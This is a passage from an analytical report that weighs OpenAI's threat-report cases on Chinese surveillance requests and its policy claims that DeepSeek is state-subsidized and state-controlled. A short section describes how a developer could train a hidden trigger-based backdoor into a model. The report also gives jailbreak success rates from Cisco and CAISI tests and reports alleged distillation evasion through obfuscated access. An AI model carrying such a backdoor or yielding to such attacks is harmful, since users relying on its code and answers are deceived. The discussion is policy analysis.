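The June case appears to be the latest on Chinese surveillance that OpenAI had published by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, was about Cambodia. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August, and the October report covered Russia and Iran. In September, OpenAI accused people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation, the use of one model's output to train another, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the connection.

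### The cases compared

| Date and case | Task given to ChatGPT | Other models named | ChatGPT's response | What OpenAI could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Peer Review | Debug a protest-monitoring tool and write its sales texts | Llama 3.1; Qwen and DeepSeek, perhaps for other work | Edited code and text | Code that called Llama; no proof of use |
| June 2025, Uncle Spam | Write code to extract profiles; help analyze them | None | Guidance on analysis; response on code not stated | Fake accounts posting the group's comments; no proof of data collection |
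| October 2025, "probe" | Write project plans and publicity | None | Not stated | Only the requests |
| October 2025, Uyghur warning system | Help write a proposal | None | Not stated | Only the requests |
| October 2025, tracing critics | Find an X account's funders and a petition's organizers | None | Public information only | Only the requests |
| February 2026, Takaichi | Plan a smear campaign | None | Refused | Matching hashtag and memes online |
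| February 2026, status reports | Edit reports on cyber special operations | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5, YOLOv8 | Edited them | Traces of several harassment campaigns; not the staffing or the model trials |
| June 2026, "key persons" | Propose a monitoring system | None | About 500 general words on data storage | Fake accounts posting the group's other content; no proof of a system |

By December 2026, the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones.

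## OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek is state-controlled, 2025 to 2026

On 13 March 2025, three weeks after the Peer Review report, OpenAI (2025) sent its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The filing described DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker that the United States restricts on security grounds.

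### What OpenAI wanted to ban

The proposal concerned the AI diffusion rule, an export rule that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers according to how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and move more countries into the top one, Tier I. It listed security requirements that the government could adopt for data centers in those countries, including a ban on using Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and Chinese-made models "that violate user privacy and create security risks".

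OpenAI did not say whether it thought all Chinese models fitted that description. It named DeepSeek elsewhere in the filing, warning of "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk settings. It did not ask the government to stop Americans from using them.

Many headlines reported something broader. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* described a proposed ban in governments, militaries and intelligence services, which is not in the filing. Wilkins's *Flailing OpenAI Calls for Ban on Chinese AI* is another example. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was not advocating restrictions on people using models like DeepSeek. It wanted more countries to have access to American computing power, provided their data centers did not rely on risky Chinese technology.

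That account of the filing is fair, but the condition could still have kept Chinese models out of data centers across much of the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, and with it the tiers the proposal relied on.

### Subsidy and ownership

OpenAI gave no figure or source for its claim that the state subsidized DeepSeek. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, flatly denied that the state subsidized DeepSeek or controlled its use, but it didn't offer evidence either.

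What was known about DeepSeek's funding in March 2025 suggested that the money did not come from the state. According to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026), Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026.

A month after OpenAI's filing, the House Select Committee on China (2025) made the most detailed official case for state ties in a bipartisan report, "DeepSeek Unmasked". The committee cited corporate filings and called the company's ties to government interests "significant", The Japan Times reported. The ties included state-linked hardware distributors and Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. CyberScoop added that DeepSeek belonged to the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a state-sponsored development scheme. Companies in such schemes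 often get cheap premises, tax breaks or grants, so some subsidy is plausible. But many Chinese technology firms have such links, and the committee itself said that Liang controlled DeepSeek, alongside High-Flyer.

The Chinese state became a shareholder in 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, including about 20 billion from Liang. Some had speculated that a state chip fund would lead the round, but Liang was the largest backer and was expected to keep control.

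State investors contributed a larger share of the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. The Information obtained details of the investors for its article *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that article, reported that state investors had contributed 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed financial firms, which invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan each.

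These percentages are shares of the money raised, and the state's share of the company is much smaller. The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If state investors put in 27% of that round's money, they got a little under 5% of the company from it.

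The second-round investors also got no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. First-round investors had no votes either, with the apparent exception of the national AI fund, which, unlike the others, did not invest through Liang's partnership. The fund put in about 980 million yuan, roughly a quarter of one percent of the company's value at the time. Nothing in the reported terms suggests that the fund can outvote Liang, though a stake that small can still matter if it comes with a board seat or a veto.

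A government can also control a company it doesn't own. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the Select Committee on China, wrote that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". It noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, had ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. It also wrote that leading developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. This supports the word "subsidized" better than what OpenAI offered in 2025, although the committee was describing the leading Chinese developers as a group.

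The Chinese government could probably stop DeepSeek from publishing its models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the government had not settled on a policy by August 2026. Xi Jinping had just given a speech calling for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". The power to block releases is substantial, and the government has it over every AI company in China. "State-controlled" usually means something narrower, such as a state-owned firm whose managers the government appoints, and there is no public evidence of that at DeepSeek. "Subject to state pressure" would have been accurate in March 2025 and still is.

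### User data

OpenAI's claim about privacy is much stronger, at least for people who use DeepSeek's website or app. According to DeepSeek's privacy policy, quoted in The Federalist (2025), the company keeps users' information "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist the country's intelligence work, so a company would have little chance of refusing a demand for users' chats. American companies must also hand over data when a court orders it, but they can challenge the order before independent judges.

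The House Select Committee on the CCP went further and alleged that DeepSeek was already funneling Americans' data to the Communist Party. The committee's Democrats summarized the technical findings, saying that data traveled to China through unsecured networks and that DeepSeek's infrastructure had links to companies such as China Mobile. Those facts would make it easy for the state to obtain the data, but they don't show that it has done so.

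The Internet Governance Project objected that no major breach of American national security attributed to China had relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. This objection bears on how much harm to expect but doesn't refute the legal duty. OpenAI also asserted, without offering evidence, that DeepSeek used the data to train more capable systems "for the CCP's use".

None of this applies in the same way to the model that people download. A file of parameters cannot send data by itself. The program that runs the model controls where text goes, and whoever installed it can inspect it or disconnect the machine from the internet. When OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was "freely available" and that users gave up their privacy in exchange, it combined a fact about the downloadable model with a risk of the hosted service. The Internet Governance Project pointed this out at the time.

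The House committees accepted the distinction in 2026. They found that a company hosting Chinese models on American soil is much less likely to pass its users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told them that it ran customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, where one version summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had a commercial agreement with the developers or had paid them.

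### Tampering and harmful requests

Downloading a model does not remove whatever its maker trained into it. OpenAI warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek "to manipulate its models to cause harm". In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase or topic, and then to write insecure code or give false answers. Outsiders would struggle to find this, because the parameters are billions of numbers and testers would have to guess the trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

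OpenAI wrote only that this "could" happen and did not allege that DeepSeek had done it. There is better evidence for a milder form of manipulation. The Select Committee found that DeepSeek's model censored its answers and shaped them to fit Communist Party propaganda. Chinese regulations require this of chatbots offered to the public, so in this respect the state does affect what DeepSeek trains into its models. This matters to someone using the model to research Xinjiang, but hardly to a company summarizing support calls.

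OpenAI's last charge was that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property. The filing links to a test by Cisco, the networking company, whose researchers used an automated attack to get around models' refusals. The attack worked on DeepSeek-R1 for all 50 harmful prompts, but some well-known American models were nearly as easy to misuse. It worked for 96% of the prompts on the largest Llama 3.1 model and 86% on OpenAI's own GPT-4o. On o1-preview, then a newer OpenAI model, it worked for 26%.

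In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported a wider gap. When testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

OpenAI was right that DeepSeek's models were more compliant than the best-protected American ones. It said this reflected how the Communist Party views American intellectual property, but that doesn't follow. A young company racing to publish may have spent little on safety training.

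### "Democratic AI" in the threat reports

OpenAI's policy filings and its threat reports use the same vocabulary. In the March filing, OpenAI called for "democratic AI", and one of the three principles it listed was to prevent governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens". The October 2025 case study on the "probe" and the Uyghur warning system opens with a reference to that filing and repeats the principle, but there OpenAI applied it to "authoritarian regimes" rather than to governments in general. OpenAI also began its June 2026 report on influence operations with democratic AI, and presented its search for authoritarian misuse as part of the same mission.

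OpenAI's threat reports and policy documents reinforce each other. The reports give concrete examples, such as a request for a system to track Uyghur travelers, to support the policy documents' warnings about autocratic AI. The policy argument gives a handful of banned accounts much wider significance. There's nothing improper about this, and a company that found such requests would have good reason to tell the government. But the cases support only part of the policy argument. They are evidence that people who appear to work for the Chinese state want AI for surveillance, though they provide no evidence about who runs DeepSeek.

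Police use of DeepSeek does not show that the Chinese state controls the company, because police can download an open-weight model without asking its maker. The Peer Review code used Meta's Llama model, but that did not mean Meta was working for Chinese embassies. The status reports of February 2026, in which police teams claimed to have tried DeepSeek-R1, are equally weak evidence of state control. OpenAI has not explicitly inferred state control from police use, but a reader who sees both claims could easily do so.

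Evidence that DeepSeek cooperated could include a contract or a version of the model that it had adapted for a police bureau. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. If true, that goes well beyond someone downloading DeepSeek's model, but the official did not publish proof.

Other claims about military use are weaker evidence of state control. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described DeepSeek as integral to the Chinese army's work on its healthcare system. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release about a letter from the committee's chairman, called the company "CCP-backed" and alleged that Nvidia had given technical support for a model used in Chinese military systems.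 The army's use of the model does not show who controls DeepSeek, just as Nvidia's help for DeepSeek does not show that the army controls Nvidia.

### The charge of protectionism

The Internet Governance Project accused OpenAI of using fear of China to shut out a competitor. It called the filing "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it treated trade as a tool of national power, and argued that OpenAI wanted the state to promote and protect it as a national champion. It also found a contradiction between a rule against Chinese models and OpenAI's definition of democratic AI. The first two of OpenAI's three principles are a free market with fair competition and the freedom of developers and users to work with AI tools as they see fit, and such a rule would limit both.

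The filing supports the critics' point that OpenAI had a commercial motive. OpenAI discussed foreign countries as a "Total Addressable Market", a term from sales planning, and wanted American diplomacy to "maximally expand" the market share of democratic AI systems. It also asked for relief from U.S. state laws. Still, a security warning can be correct even when the company giving it stands to profit, and the privacy warning about DeepSeek's app was largely correct. The commercial motive is a reason to check each claim, and OpenAI gave the least evidence for its claims that the Chinese state subsidized and controlled DeepSeek.

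OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one, wrote that "we need both", and wanted developers abroad to build on "American rails". At the time, its last open-weight language model was GPT-2, released in 2019. In August 2025 it released two more, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a license that lets almost anyone use and modify them. The smaller one can run on a good home computer.

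That release left OpenAI, like Meta, with no control over downloaded copies. OpenAI evidently thought this was worth accepting, partly so that people who wanted an open model would have an American one. OpenAI had not won that market by November 2026, when the chairmen of the two House committees said American developers still offered nothing that matched the Chinese models on price, performance and flexibility.

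### Copying, and sales to Chinese companies

In 2026 OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek focused on distillation, the copying of OpenAI's models through their output. OpenAI and Microsoft first raised this in January 2025, shortly after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo about it. The memo's title, as Mahmood gives it in testimony to Congress, refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

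In the memo, OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees", according to a Reuters story in The News. According to FDD's summary, the employees allegedly hid where they were connecting from by using third-party routers, and DeepSeek also relied on unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services. As with the threat reports, outsiders cannot examine the evidence, which is in OpenAI's logs. American industry leaders had told the Select Committee something similar in 2025, including that DeepSeek employees had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts.

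The White House took up the complaint in April 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named China among the foreign actors running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International.

Distillation is a separate matter from state control, since a private company has commercial reasons to do it. If OpenAI is right, copying explains part of DeepSeek's rapid progress without a state subsidy. Critics also objected to the complaint coming from a company that had asked, in the March 2025 filing, for the freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work. OpenAI could answer that its terms of use forbid customers from using its output to build rival models, but the writers and publishers whose work it trained on had not agreed to that training either.

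OpenAI's position grew more complicated in July 2026, when OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The sales were legal, but all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to China's military. After the newspaper contacted it, OpenAI said it had suspended access for Alibaba-affiliated users the previous month over concerns about illicit use, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

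In its 2025 filing, OpenAI wanted China placed in a tier "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems". OpenAI broke none of its own rules by selling to subsidiaries in Singapore, since they were outside China, but the American government had singled out their parent companies. One of those parents, Tencent, had also put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek the month before the Financial Times published its story, and was one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors.
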